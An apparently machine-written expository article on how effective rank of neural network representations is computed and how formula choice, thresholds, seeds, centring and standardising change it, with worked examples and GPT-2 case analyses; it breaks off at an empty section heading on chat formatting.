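# How reliable effective-rank measurements of neural network representations are: seeds, thresholds and reshaping

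## What effective rank is and how it is measured

Effective rank is an estimate of how many independent directions a matrix uses substantially. Signal-processing engineers first needed such an estimate, and researchers now compute it on neural network representations, usually to learn whether a layer with 768 units varies in hundreds of ways or only a handful. Several formulas share the name, and two of them can give results that differ by a factor of two or more on the same data. The result also depends on the inputs, how the data is prepared, where the threshold is set and which training run of the network is measured. Interpreting a reported effective rank of 12 therefore requires knowing what the formula counts and how much the result would change if someone measured again.

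### From activations to a spectrum

A neural network processes an input in layers of units, and each unit produces one number, its activation, for every input. Recording the activations of a 768-unit layer for 1,000 sentences gives a table with 1,000 rows and 768 columns. This table is the representation matrix, with one row per input (or per token, the word-piece that a language model reads) and one column per unit.

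The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its rows need. For example, a matrix with a row for each of three inputs and a column for each of two units might have rows (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6). The second unit's value is always twice the first's, so all three rows lie on a single line through the origin and the rank is 1.

If the last entry changes from 6 to 6.01, the three points no longer lie exactly on a line, and the rank jumps to 2. Real activations carry rounding error and small irregularities from the inputs, so a representation matrix will nearly always have the highest rank its shape allows. Exact rank is therefore 768 for almost every 768-unit layer and can't be used to distinguish between them. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022), the paper that made effective rank popular for judging learned representations, calls exact rank "too rigid" because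 round-off alone can change it dramatically.

Singular values measure how strong a matrix is along different directions, which rank does not. A direction is a set of weights, one per unit, whose squares add up to one. To find the matrix's strength along a direction, we compute the weighted sum of each row, square these sums, add them up and take the square root. The first singular value, $\sigma_1$, is the largest strength along any direction. The second, $\sigma_2$, is the largest strength among directions at right angles to the first, and each later value is the largest among directions at right angles to all the earlier ones. The full list, largest first, is the spectrum, and the exact rank is the number of entries above zero. In the small table, the singular values are 8.37 and 0 before the change, and 8.37 and roughly 0.003 after it. The change raises the rank from 1 to 2, but the second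 direction is about three thousand times weaker than the first.

The squared singular values add up to the sum of all the squared entries in the matrix, so each square is a share of the matrix's total "energy". If the researcher first subtracts each column's mean, energy becomes variance, and the squared singular values (divided by a constant) are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, the units-by-units table of how units vary together. Many papers start from the covariance matrix and never mention singular values, and this choice can change the measured effective rank.

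### Five formulas on one spectrum

Suppose a layer's representation matrix has singular values 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 16. Their squares, 64, 16, 4, 1 and 1, add up to 86. The exact rank is 5, although the first direction dominates.

Effective rank is meant to give what Del Giudice (2020), in a tutorial for personality psychologists, describes as an equivalent number of orthogonal dimensions with equal variance. A value of 2.2 would mean that the data are about as spread out as data with equal variance along 2.2 directions. There are many ways to calculate such a number.

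The crudest measure is the cut-off rank, the number of singular values above a chosen fraction of the largest. With a fraction of 0.1, the threshold is 0.8 and all five values exceed it. With 0.2, the threshold is 1.6 and three do. Numerical software instead bases the threshold on rounding precision. The rule that Garrido and colleagues cite multiplies the largest singular value by the longer side of the matrix and by about $10^{-7}$ (for 32-bit numbers), which for a table of 25,600 rows gives a threshold of 0.26% of the largest value. Because a value just above the threshold counts as much as $\sigma_1$, the cut-off rank is sensitive to values near the threshold but not to the sizes of the others.

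Explained-variance rank adds up energy instead of counting heads. It is the smallest $k$ for which the first $k$ squared singular values hold a chosen share of the total. In the example the running shares are:

- one direction: 64/86 = 74.4%
- two: 80/86 = 93.0%
- three: 84/86 = 97.7%
- four: 85/86 = 98.8%
- five: 100%

The effective rank of the example spectrum is therefore 2 at 90%, 3 at 95% and 5 at 99%. *Transferable reconstruction of equilibria in network dynamics from sentinel nodes* (2026) uses this as its main measure, at 99% and 99.9%, but describes any choice of threshold as arbitrary and so adds two threshold-free measures. *Effective Rank of a Matrix*, a post on the Chinese blog kexue.fm, notes that the formula discards some directions of a large matrix even when all its singular values are equal and none deserves discarding. With 100 equal directions, for example, the 95% rank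 is 95. The post also applies its tolerance to the square root of the energy share. With a 5% tolerance, the example spectrum then has rank 2 instead of the usual 3, because $\sqrt{0.930} = 0.964$, which is above 0.95.

The entropy effective rank needs no threshold. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, wanted to tune parameters until a matrix lost rank, and a whole number gives an optimiser no slope to follow. The usual workaround was to shrink one particular small singular value. They objected that this is very sensitive to noise, requires knowing the target rank in advance and ignores the rest of the spectrum. Their formula first turns the singular values into shares, $p_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$, and then takes the exponential of the Shannon entropy of those shares:

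$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Shannon entropy measures how evenly a set of shares is spread. For $k$ equal shares it is $\ln k$, so its exponential is $k$. In the example, the shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16. Their entropy is $\ln 2$ × (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.693 × 1.875 = 1.300, so the effective rank is $e^{1.300}$ = 3.67. Roy and Vetterli prove that the effective rank always lies between 1 and the exact rank, and that it stays the same when the matrix is multiplied by a constant, rotated or transposed.

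The same calculation applied to the squares of the singular values gives a much lower number. The shares become 64/86, 16/86, 4/86, 1/86 and 1/86, the entropy terms are 0.2199 + 0.3129 + 0.1427 + 0.0518 + 0.0518 = 0.7791, and $e^{0.7791}$ = 2.18. Both versions arguably follow the 2007 definition, depending on which matrix it is applied to. The formula normalises the singular values when applied to the representation matrix, and their squares when applied to its covariance matrix, whose own singular values are those squares (up to a constant). Roy and Vetterli motivate their measure with the covariance matrix of a two-dimensional Gaussian with highly correlated components, which has rank 2 but an effective rank only slightly above 1.

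They also give the effective rank an operational meaning, using a 1960 result by Campbell. When one multiplies together the components of many independent random vectors, each with $M$ components, the number of coefficients needed per vector to approximate the product with vanishing error tends to the effective rank. The effective rank therefore acts as an average number of significant dimensions out of $M$. This derivation treats the singular values as variances. The variances of a network's activations are the squared singular values of the representation matrix, so for activations Campbell's interpretation applies to the 2.18, not the 3.67. Papers that normalise the singular values without squaring them seldom mention this.

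The participation ratio is the squared sum of the squares divided by the sum of the fourth powers:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^4} = \frac{86^2}{4096 + 256 + 16 + 1 + 1} = \frac{7396}{4370} = 1.69$$

The participation ratio is older than the entropy form. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) traces it to Bell and Dean (1970) and to a 2017 paper by Gao and colleagues. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) notes that physicists use its reciprocal to tell whether a quantum state spreads over a whole material or sits on a few sites. It also rewrites the participation ratio as the exact rank, reduced according to how uneven the squared singular values are. If $\mu$ is their mean and $s^2$ their variance, the participation ratio is the rank divided by $1 + s^2/\mu^2$. In the example, this is 5 divided by 2.95, which again gives 1.69.

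Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them, here 86/64 = 1.34. *Representations Have Trajectories* (Gowda and Mittal, 2026) credits it to Rudelson and Vershynin (2007). It takes little compute, since the numerator is just the sum of all squared entries and only $\sigma_1$ takes more work. But it ignores the shape of the tail, so it would still be 1.34 whether the remaining 22 units of energy were in one direction or fifty.

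The four threshold-free measures fall in the same order on every spectrum. Stable rank never exceeds the participation ratio. The participation ratio never exceeds the entropy form on the same squared values because, as *BenchScope* (2026) explains, it is the exponential of a different entropy (Rényi's, of order 2) that gives dominant components more weight. The entropy form on squared values never exceeds the one on unsquared values, since squaring increases the largest values' share of the total. The sizes of the gaps depend mostly on the tail of the spectrum. The table below adds 100 more directions of strength 0.1 to the example as a crude stand-in for noise. Together they hold about 1.1% of the energy.

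| Formula | 8, 4, 2, 1, 1 | The same plus 100 values of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | 5 | 105 |
| Cut-off rank at 0.1 of the largest | 5 | 5 |
| Cut-off rank at 0.2 of the largest | 3 | 3 |
| Explained-variance rank at 90% | 2 | 2 |
| Explained-variance rank at 95% | 3 | 3 |
| Explained-variance rank at 99% | 5 | 18 |
| Entropy effective rank, singular values | 3.67 | 25.5 |
| Entropy effective rank, squares | 2.18 | 2.42 |
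| Participation ratio | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Stable rank | 1.34 | 1.36 |

The entropy form on singular values rises sevenfold, while stable rank barely changes. *OpticalRec* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, prefers this form to exact rank because it down-weights near-zero singular values. Each one has little effect, but a hundred together can still dominate the result, because a direction with a hundredth of another's strength has a ten-thousandth of its energy but gets a hundredth of its weight in this formula. This sensitivity is useful to someone who suspects that a network stores useful information in many faint directions, but not to someone who suspects those directions are noise.

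### One name, several formulas

Having several formulas would cause little trouble if authors always named the one they used. *MLoRA* (2026) distinguishes the entropy form, the participation ratio and the algebraic rank. More commonly, authors write "effective rank" and leave the definition, which can be almost any of the formulas above, to a methods section or an appendix.

Four papers from 2026 define effective rank in four different ways, and the running example has a different value under each. Gowda and Mittal use the entropy form on singular values, which gives 3.67. Arbel, Terver and Ponce (2026), in *PEIRA*, use the exponential of the entropy of a covariance matrix's spectrum, which gives 2.18. They credit this definition to Garrido and colleagues, who actually normalise the singular values of the embedding matrix itself, which gives 3.67. Wang and Ma (2026), in *A Patch is More Than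 a Token*, use the participation ratio, which gives 1.69. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) uses an explained-variance rank at a stated tolerance, which gives 3 at a tolerance of 5%.

Different formulas for effective rank can give very different values for the same published data. Wang and Ma take a single patch of an image, show it to a pretrained vision network under slightly different crops and scales, and measure how many directions the patch's activations vary in. For the smallest network they report an effective rank of 2.50 and conclude that about two dominant directions carry most of the structure. They keep eight directions and report that the first four hold, on average, 61.55%, 13.25%, 7.90% and 5.41% of the energy. If the remaining 11.9% is spread evenly over the last four, the participation ratio of this averaged spectrum is 2.4, close to the reported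 value. The entropy form gives 3.8 when applied to the squared singular values and 6.7, out of a possible 8, when applied to the singular values themselves. These figures are rough, because averaging over patches before applying a formula gives a different result from averaging afterwards, but the gap between them is far too wide for that to explain.

Effective ranks computed with different formulas can't be converted into one another, because two spectra can have the same participation ratio and differ widely in entropy. Comparing two papers therefore requires the spectra or the results of several formulas. Truong and Phan (2026), in *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, come close to providing the second. For each activation matrix they report a cut-off rank at $10^{-4}$ of the largest singular value, explained-variance ranks at 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.9%, and the participation ratio, which they too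 call the effective rank.

### What researchers use it for

Effective rank is most commonly used to detect representation collapse. Some training methods, especially those that learn from unlabelled images by predicting one view of an image from another, can drift towards giving nearly the same output for every input. Arbel and colleagues define collapse more broadly, as features that span fewer dimensions than they could. The training loss may look normal while this happens, and without labels there is no accuracy score to reveal the problem. Effective rank needs only the activations, so Garrido and colleagues proposed using it to choose between training settings when no labels exist.

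Other studies track effective rank during training. Gowda and Mittal trained 4,084 small networks on synthetic problems and logged stable rank and entropy effective rank at intervals. They classed a run as fully collapsed if its stable rank was at most 1.05, both at its lowest point and at the end, and its final entropy effective rank was at most 1.5; 27% of the runs met these criteria. They required both measures because, as described above, stable rank is sensitive to one dominant direction, while entropy effective rank is sensitive to how many other directions still contribute. For example, the spectrum 8, 4, 2, 1, 1 has a stable rank of 1.34, below the 1.5 they use as the general threshold for a low-rank state, but its entropy effective rank of 3.67 is well above the limit for full collapse.

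A third group counts the directions that a behaviour or a training step uses. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* subtracts a language model's activations before alignment training (which teaches it, among other things, to refuse harmful requests) from its activations afterwards, input by input, and takes the effective rank of the table of differences. A well-known line of work describes refusal by a single direction, which in this framework is the special case of keeping only the first direction. Here the effective rank is itself the finding, since a claim that alignment changes a model along few directions is a claim about effective rank. The choice of formula therefore matters more than in monitoring, where a sudden drop may show up with any formula.

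### Reliability and validity

An effective-rank measurement can be unreliable, meaning that repeating it gives a different result. A reliable measurement can still be invalid, meaning that it doesn't show what the researcher claims it does.

Wang and Ma measured effective rank on two separate sets of 4,096 patches in four sizes of the vision network. From the smallest network to the largest, it was 2.51, 2.38, 2.18 and 2.03 in the first set and 2.50, 2.38, 2.19 and 2.02 in the second. The two sets differ by at most 0.01 at each size, far less than the fall of about half a unit across sizes, so the choice of patches doesn't explain the trend. They measured only one trained network of each size, however, so these figures don't show how much the values would shift if the networks were trained again.

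The agreement also does not establish what 2.5 means. On the averaged energies, the entropy-based effective rank also falls as networks get larger, from about 6.7 to about 6.2 when computed on singular values and from 3.8 to 3.0 when computed on their squares. The claim that variation becomes more concentrated in larger networks therefore holds under these formulas too, but the claim that it occupies about two directions depends on the formula. Comparisons between matrices of the same kind, measured in the same way, will often be more reliable than the absolute number.

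Gowda and Mittal trained a grid of 2,268 configurations with each of three seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices), and 41.8%, 41.2% and 42.5% of runs collapsed. The proportion is therefore reliable, but many individual configurations could still have collapsed under one seed and recovered under another. Their evidence on validity is mixed. In the synthetic runs, only 0.9% of collapsed networks reached a low training loss, compared with 83% of those that dipped and recovered. In their experiments on real-world models, the link between rank and success depended on the configuration, and they do not interpret it as causal.

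Garrido and colleagues ran the fullest test of validity among these papers, comparing effective rank with classification accuracy over 110 models, 5 training methods and 11 datasets. Choosing settings by effective rank alone, instead of by labelled validation data, lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point on average. Some link is expected because a linear classifier placed on top of a representation can't create directions that the representation lacks, so low rank limits what the classifier can do. But they call high rank necessary, not sufficient. For one method, the run with the highest rank did not have the best accuracy on a dataset of car models. They also advise comparing only runs of a single method, because rank is only one of several influences on performance. Even a matrix of independent random numbers, which represents nothing, has nearly equal singular values if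 it has enough rows, and so an effective rank close to the maximum.

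## Effective rank in GPT-2 at different thresholds

Changing the threshold can alter a layer's effective rank far more than resampling the inputs did in Wang and Ma's vision networks. In *CAST*, Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025) tried eight thresholds on GPT-2, a 12-layer language model OpenAI released in 2019. One layer's effective rank fell from 507 at the lowest threshold to 64 at the highest, out of a possible 768.

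### The matrix and the sweep

Fu and colleagues don't decompose the representation matrix. They decompose an estimate of what a layer does to it. Let $H_i$ be the table of activations entering a layer, with one row per token, and $H_{i+1}$ the table leaving it. After subtracting the column means from both, they find the square matrix $T_i$ that comes closest, in the least-squares sense, to turning the first into the second:

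$$H_{i+1} \approx H_i T_i, \qquad T_i = H_i^{\dagger} H_{i+1}$$

Here $H_i^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $H_i$, a substitute for the inverse that exists for any matrix. In GPT-2, $T_i$ is a 768 × 768 matrix regardless of how many tokens are used to estimate it. Its singular values, or gains, are the factors by which the layer's linear part stretches or shrinks its input along each direction. Fu and colleagues use "effective rank" to mean the cut-off rank of $T_i$ at a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the largest gain, although they cite Roy and Vetterli's entropy paper for it.

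A count of gains can differ greatly from the number of directions the activations occupy. If a layer copied its input unchanged, $T_i$ would be the identity matrix and have an effective rank of 768, even if five directions accounted for 99% of the variance in the activations.

The main results use 2,000 sequences from Wikipedia articles. The effective rank is 683, 740 and 728 in layers 0 to 2, drops to 323 in layer 3 and then climbs steadily to 756 in layer 11. Fu and colleagues interpret this as a cycle in which the model extracts features, compresses them into abstractions and expands them again to produce its output. RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one, has no such dip.

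The GPT-2 analysis was repeated on 500 samples, with the threshold $\varepsilon$ set to each power of ten from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-1}$, to test whether the pattern depends on $\varepsilon$. Effective rank stayed at about 763 to 764 in layers 0 and 1 at every threshold. It varied moderately in layers 2 and 11, where its standard deviation across thresholds was 12–15% of the mean. In layers 3 to 10 the standard deviation exceeded 20% of the mean, and in layer 3 effective rank ranged from 64 to 507.

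The dip at layer 3 appears at either threshold, but its depth depends on which one is used. Layer 3 has two thirds as many directions as the first two layers at one threshold (507 against 763) and one twelfth as many at the other.

At the default threshold of $10^{-5}$, the effective rank in the sweep averages 391.6 across layers, but the twelve counts in the main results average 561. Something besides the threshold must have differed, because layer 0 has 683 directions in the main results and about 763 at every threshold in the sweep. The effective rank also depends on how $T_i$ is estimated. In a separate comparison, it was 43.9 with the pseudoinverse and 86.8 with ridge regression, which penalises large entries in $T_i$. Fu and colleagues conclude that ridge regression inflates the rank, but they give no threshold for either figure, and both are far below 391.6.

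### Why a smooth spectrum makes the count unstable

Moving the threshold changes the count by the number of singular values between the old and new thresholds. If a matrix has ten singular values near 1 and the rest below 0.001, any threshold from 0.001 to 0.5 gives a count of ten. If the values instead shrink gradually, every move of the threshold changes the count, most quickly where the values are closest together.

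A gap also protects the count against small errors in the matrix. By Weyl's inequality, an error can't move any singular value by more than the error's own largest singular value, so no value can cross a threshold in the middle of a wide enough gap. In a smooth spectrum, some values always lie close to the threshold, and a small error can push them across.

The reported counts for layer 3 fit a smooth spectrum. Lowering the threshold from $10^{-1}$ to $10^{-8}$ raises the count by 443, or about 63 for each factor of ten. The count also rises by 63, from 1 to 64, between the largest singular value and a tenth of it. Both rates match a geometric decay in which each singular value is about 3.6% smaller than the one before. Two counts can't prove that the decay is this regular throughout, but the table below shows what the other thresholds would give if it is. The last column shows an invented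 layer with 300 singular values above a tenth of the largest and none of the others above $10^{-8}$.

| Threshold | Layer 3, assuming geometric decay | Invented layer with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-1}$ | 64 (reported) | 300 |
| $10^{-2}$ | 127 | 300 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 191 | 300 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 254 | 300 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 317 | 300 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 380 | 300 |
| $10^{-7}$ | 444 | 300 |
| $10^{-8}$ | 507 (reported) | 300 |

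Layer 3 appears to compress more than the other layer at a threshold of $10^{-4}$, but less at $10^{-5}$. GPT-2's first two layers have higher counts than layer 3 at every threshold, so their ordering relative to layer 3 doesn't depend on the threshold.

The threshold is a fraction of the largest singular value, so a change in that value alone can change how many directions are counted. If it doubled and the other singular values stayed the same, layer 3's count would fall by about 19, assuming geometric decay.

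Fu and colleagues recommend thresholds from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-2}$ and call this range stable. This is true for layers 0 and 1, but if layer 3's singular values decay geometrically, its count would fall from 444 to 127 within the range, a factor of 3.5. The variation figures can't show whether the count is steady within the range, because a layer with 64 and 507 directions at the two extreme thresholds and a constant 390 in between would have a standard deviation of 33% of its mean, which is also above 20%. But a constant count would require a gap in the spectrum, and Fu and colleagues attribute the middle layers' sensitivity to the lack of one. The singular values of these layers are spread over several orders of magnitude, with many close to the thresholds. Fu and colleagues exclude the extremes because of numerical noise below $10^{-7}$ and overly aggressive filtering above $10^{-2}$,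 but neither reason implies that the count is steady in between. Their advice to be cautious with the middle layers is better supported than their claim of a stable range.

Thresholds in the lower part of the recommended range may also count singular values produced by rounding error. Fu and colleagues estimate $T_i$ in 32-bit arithmetic, and the rounding rule that Garrido and colleagues cite puts the threshold for a 768-by-768 matrix at about $8 \times 10^{-5}$ of the largest singular value. The rule is cautious, but the default of $10^{-5}$ is already below that threshold.

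Under geometric decay, the first 64 directions hold 99% of the summed squared singular values, so directions 65 to 507 fall within the last 1%. In a representation matrix, that would be a strong reason to ignore them. It is a weaker reason for $T_i$, because a direction with a small gain can still carry a sizeable signal if the incoming activations are strong along it.

### When theory predicts the number

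A threshold is easier to judge when there is an independent reason to expect a particular number of dimensions. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that provides such a reason. Five hidden processes run in parallel, and each emits a symbol at every step. Three processes have three possible symbols and two have four, and each of the 432 combinations becomes a single token. A small network of the same type as GPT-2, with 4 layers of 120 units, is trained on only these tokens to predict the next one.

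To predict well, the network has to track what the tokens so far imply about the hidden state of each process. A process with three hidden states requires two numbers, because the three state probabilities add up to one. The two four-symbol processes have a different internal structure but also require two numbers each. Tracking the five processes separately therefore takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while tracking every combination of states jointly takes $3^5 - 1 = 242$.

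Shai and colleagues measured the explained-variance rank of the activations after the last layer, using a 95% threshold. The rank fell from about 100 before training and levelled off at 11. They applied the same threshold to the theoretical predictions, which gave 10 dimensions for separate tracking and 135 for joint tracking. The joint figure is well below the full 242 dimensions because the variance is spread unevenly across them, so comparing the measured 11 with 242 would have exaggerated the contrast.

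A network with 120 units can't have an effective rank of 135, so its result alone doesn't rule out joint tracking. Shai and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with up to 480 units, enough for all 242 dimensions, and the networks still tended towards the low-dimensional form.

They acknowledge that the 95% threshold is somewhat arbitrary and report that any threshold from 90% to 99% leads to the same qualitative conclusions, though they give no counts for the others. The claim is plausible, because the measured rank would have to grow more than tenfold, from 10 to 135, to fit the wrong hypothesis. Close agreement with the exact predicted number is less robust. When they varied one process at a time, theory predicted two dimensions for each, but two of the five needed four to reach 95%. A recurrent network (an older design that reads tokens one by one) with 64 units settled at about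 16 dimensions instead of 10. Its variance built up more gradually from one direction to the next, so a different threshold would probably change its count noticeably.

Theory also predicts that the network's embedding matrix, which turns each token into its initial activations, spans 12 dimensions, two for each three-symbol process and three for each four-symbol process. Shai and colleagues found about 12 non-negligible singular values.

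This approach works because it uses designed data. Nobody can derive how many dimensions GPT-2 should need for Wikipedia articles, so there is no expected value to check 64, 323 or 507 against.

Without a prediction, researchers often check that their conclusions hold at several thresholds. *SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) keeps the directions that hold 99% of the variance in an image network's activations and uses them to compute two scores for how the activations respond when the image is shifted, rotated or rescaled. The scores changed with depth in the same way at 95%, 97%, 99% and 99.5%. This supports the trends in the scores but not any particular number of retained directions, which could change a great deal without affecting the trends.

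### Thresholds from a model of noise

Statisticians have tried to replace arbitrary thresholds by asking how large the singular values of pure noise would be. The psychologist John Horn proposed the best-known method, parallel analysis, in 1965. The researcher first computes the eigenvalues of the data's correlation matrix, $\lambda_1 \geq \lambda_2 \geq \dots$, and then generates many tables of independent random numbers with the same numbers of rows and columns. If $\bar\lambda_j$ is the average $j$-th eigenvalue of the random tables, the researcher keeps components in order for as long as

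$$\lambda_j > \bar\lambda_j$$

Many later users replace the average with the 95th percentile, which is stricter.

The comparison is necessary because random data can look structured in a finite sample. If the units are unrelated, every eigenvalue of the true correlation matrix is 1, but the largest eigenvalue of the sample correlation matrix, computed from a large random table with $N$ rows and $d$ columns, is close to $(1 + \sqrt{d/N})^2$. For 768 units and 7,680 inputs this is 1.73, so an observed eigenvalue of 1.5 is not evidence of structure.

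Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, derive a threshold directly. They model the observed matrix as $Y = X + \sigma Z$, where $X$ has low rank, $Z$ is noise whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and $\sigma$ is the noise level. If $Y$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, with $m$ no larger than $n$ and $\beta = m/n$, the threshold is

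$$\tau_* = \sqrt{2(\beta+1) + \frac{8\beta}{(\beta+1) + \sqrt{\beta^2 + 14\beta + 1}}} \; \sqrt{n}\,\sigma$$

For a square matrix, the first factor is $4/\sqrt{3}$, or about 2.309. For 768 units and 7,680 inputs, $\beta$ is 0.1, the first factor is 1.58, and the threshold is about 139$\sigma$. Noise alone produces singular values up to $(1 + \sqrt{\beta})\sqrt{n}\,\sigma$, or about 115$\sigma$.

The threshold is higher than needed to exclude noise because it is chosen to reconstruct $X$ as accurately as possible. Noise tilts weak directions, and including a badly tilted one makes the reconstruction worse. In a square matrix, a real direction becomes visible above the noise once its strength exceeds $\sqrt{n}\,\sigma$, but the rule keeps it only if its strength exceeds $\sqrt{3}$ times that. Counting the singular values above $\tau_*$ can therefore underestimate the number of detectable directions.

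Both methods make assumptions that activations violate. The most basic is that there is noise to remove. A trained network with randomness such as dropout turned off gives the same activations for the same text every time, apart from rounding differences. A direction with little variance could be a rarely used feature, so treating it as noise is a judgment about what matters.

The methods also treat rows as independent, but tokens from one passage share a topic and a context. If the 7,680 rows were 768 independent rows repeated ten times, random data would produce eigenvalues up to about 4, and many of these chance eigenvalues would exceed the threshold of 1.73. Units in the same layer can also differ widely in variance, which violates Gavish and Donoho's assumption of a single noise level. Parallel analysis avoids this second problem because it uses a correlation matrix, which puts every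 unit on the same scale.

The CAST matrices also violate the assumption of a single noise level, because the pseudoinverse divides by the singular values of $H_i$. Errors in $T_i$ are therefore largest along the directions in which the incoming activations vary least.

Finally, Gavish and Donoho assume that $X$ has a small rank compared with the size of the matrix, so that most singular values are noise. When $\sigma$ is unknown, they set the threshold for a square matrix at 2.858 times the median singular value. On a geometrically decaying spectrum like the one fitted to layer 3, this rule keeps 355 of the 768 directions. This count doesn't measure noise, because the median is always halfway down the list and, at this rate of decay, 2.858 times the median is 29 places further up. A matrix twice as wide with the same rate of decay would get a count of about 739, even if its first 768 singular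 values were identical.

### Whether entropy avoids the choice

Wringe, Trefzer and Stepney (2024), in *Reservoir Computing Benchmarks*, call the usual rank threshold "essentially arbitrary" and ask authors to state it. As an alternative, they offer the entropy effective rank, which "has no arbitrary cutoff". Reservoir computing uses a fixed random network, or even a physical material, and trains only the output, so researchers use rank to judge how well the fixed part separates different inputs.

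The entropy form solves part of the problem because it responds smoothly to small changes in the matrix and nearly ignores values at the level of rounding error. In the geometric spectrum fitted to layer 3, removing every direction less than a thousandth as strong as the strongest lowers the entropy effective rank by less than 1%, from about 75, but cuts the count at a threshold of $10^{-8}$ from 507 to 191.

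But the entropy formula still depends on the power to which the singular values are raised, which determines how much weak directions count. On the layer 3 spectrum, the effective rank is 75 for the singular values and 37 for their squares, the same as cut-off ranks with thresholds of about 7% and 27% of the largest value. For other powers, the result on a spectrum of this kind would be roughly 75 divided by the power. The power works much like a threshold, except that authors usually take it from the formula instead of choosing it. The same power can also correspond to different thresholds on different spectra, as the earlier example with 100 faint directions shows.

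The main CAST results allow a comparison on real data, because Fu and colleagues report the entropy of the normalised singular values alongside each count. Taking the exponential gives the entropy effective rank:

| GPT-2 layer | Cut-off rank | Entropy effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 683 | 503 |
| 1 | 740 | 645 |
| 2 | 728 | 665 |
| 3 | 323 | 321 |
| 8 | 540 | 528 |
| 9 | 628 | 614 |
| 10 | 711 | 685 |
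| 11 | 756 | 713 |

Layer 3 has the lowest effective rank of all twelve layers by both measures, which further supports the dip. Other comparisons change with the measure. Layers 1, 2 and 10 are in descending order by cut-off rank but ascending order by entropy. Layer 0 has 143 more directions than layer 8 by cut-off rank and 25 fewer by entropy.

The entropy also conflicts with the paper's threshold sweep. It can be 321 with 323 counted directions only if those 323 singular values are nearly equal and the rest are negligible. The count would then barely change between thresholds of $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-1}$, but in the sweep, layer 3 had only 64 directions left at $10^{-1}$. If the main results use the default threshold, the two analyses of layer 3 can't have measured the same spectrum.

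## Centring, scaling and prompt formatting before the decomposition

Before computing a representation matrix's singular values, researchers often subtract each unit's mean, rescale the units to equal variance or, with language models, wrap every prompt in formatting tokens. These choices change the singular values, so they can change the effective rank even when the formula and threshold stay fixed. In Yuki Nakamura's *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, subtracting the mean raised the effective rank of one matrix from 12 to 78.

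### Subtracting the mean

Consider a layer with three units and four inputs:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| B | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| C | 9 | 11 | 9 |
| D | 9 | 9 | 11 |

Each unit averages 10 across the four inputs and is 1 above or below that average on each input, so the inputs share an offset of (10, 10, 10). The total energy, which is the sum of the squared entries, is 1,212. The offset contributes 1,200 and the differences between inputs contribute 12. The singular values are 34.70, 2 and 2. The first direction weights the three units equally and accounts for 99.3% of the energy.

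Centring subtracts each column's mean, which turns every 11 into 1 and every 9 into −1. This removes the offset's energy and leaves the other 12 units of energy split equally among three directions, so the singular values become 2, 2 and 2.

| Formula | Uncentred | Centred |
|---|---|---|
| Explained-variance rank at 95% | 1 | 3 |
| Entropy effective rank, singular values | 1.50 | 3 |
| Entropy effective rank, squares | 1.05 | 3 |
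| Participation ratio | 1.01 | 3 |
| Stable rank | 1.01 | 3 |

Both columns are correct, because the four rows point in almost the same direction from the origin but differ from one another in three independent ways.

Centring never increases a singular value, and it lowers the exact rank by at most one. The effective rank rises here because centring shrinks the largest singular value but not the others. It can also fall when the offset lies along a direction in which the inputs hardly vary and has about as much energy as their main direction of variation, because centring then removes a direction that had counted towards the effective rank.

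Many networks produce an offset even before training. ReLU, for example, replaces negative values with zero, so its outputs have averages above zero, which form a shared offset. In *Representation anisotropy from nonlinear functions*, Liu passed 10,000 random inputs through an untrained layer of 400 units. With ReLU, the first singular value was much larger than the rest, and its direction weighted every unit equally. With tanh, which treats positive and negative values symmetrically, no singular value stood out.

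The effect of a moderate offset can depend strongly on the formula used. In an idealised layer whose units receive independent, normally distributed inputs, the offset holds $1/\pi$ of the energy after ReLU, or 32%. With 400 units and a very large number of inputs, centring raises the participation ratio from about 10 to 400. It raises the explained-variance rank at 95% only from 371 to 380, because even before centring, most of the energy needed to reach 95% lies outside the offset.

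### Equalising the variances

Standardising means centring each column and dividing it by its standard deviation, so that every unit has a variance of 1. The squared singular values are then proportional to the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which Horn's parallel analysis also uses.

Suppose unit 3 in the centred table varied by 10 instead of 1. The singular values would be 20, 2 and 2, and the participation ratio would be 1.04. Standardising shrinks unit 3 to the same scale as the others and brings the participation ratio back to 3.

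Standardising can also lower the effective rank, because it equalises variance across units but not across directions. For example, a layer might have one unit with variance 9 and nine identical units with variance 1, uncorrelated with the first. The nine identical units form a single direction with total variance 9, so the layer has two equally strong directions and a participation ratio of 2. Standardising reduces the first unit's variance to 1 but leaves the variance of the shared direction at 9, so the participation ratio falls to 1.22.

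Standardising also makes the result depend on the choice of axes. Two uncorrelated units with variances of 100 and 1 have a participation ratio of 2 after standardising. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, each new coordinate has a variance of 50.5, their correlation is 0.98, and standardising them gives a participation ratio of 1.02. Centring alone gives 1.02 on both sets of axes, because rotation doesn't change singular values. Standardising therefore makes most sense when the individual units are meaningful. Even then, it gives a unit that varies only through rounding error as much weight as any other.

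### How chat formatting enters a comparison of two models

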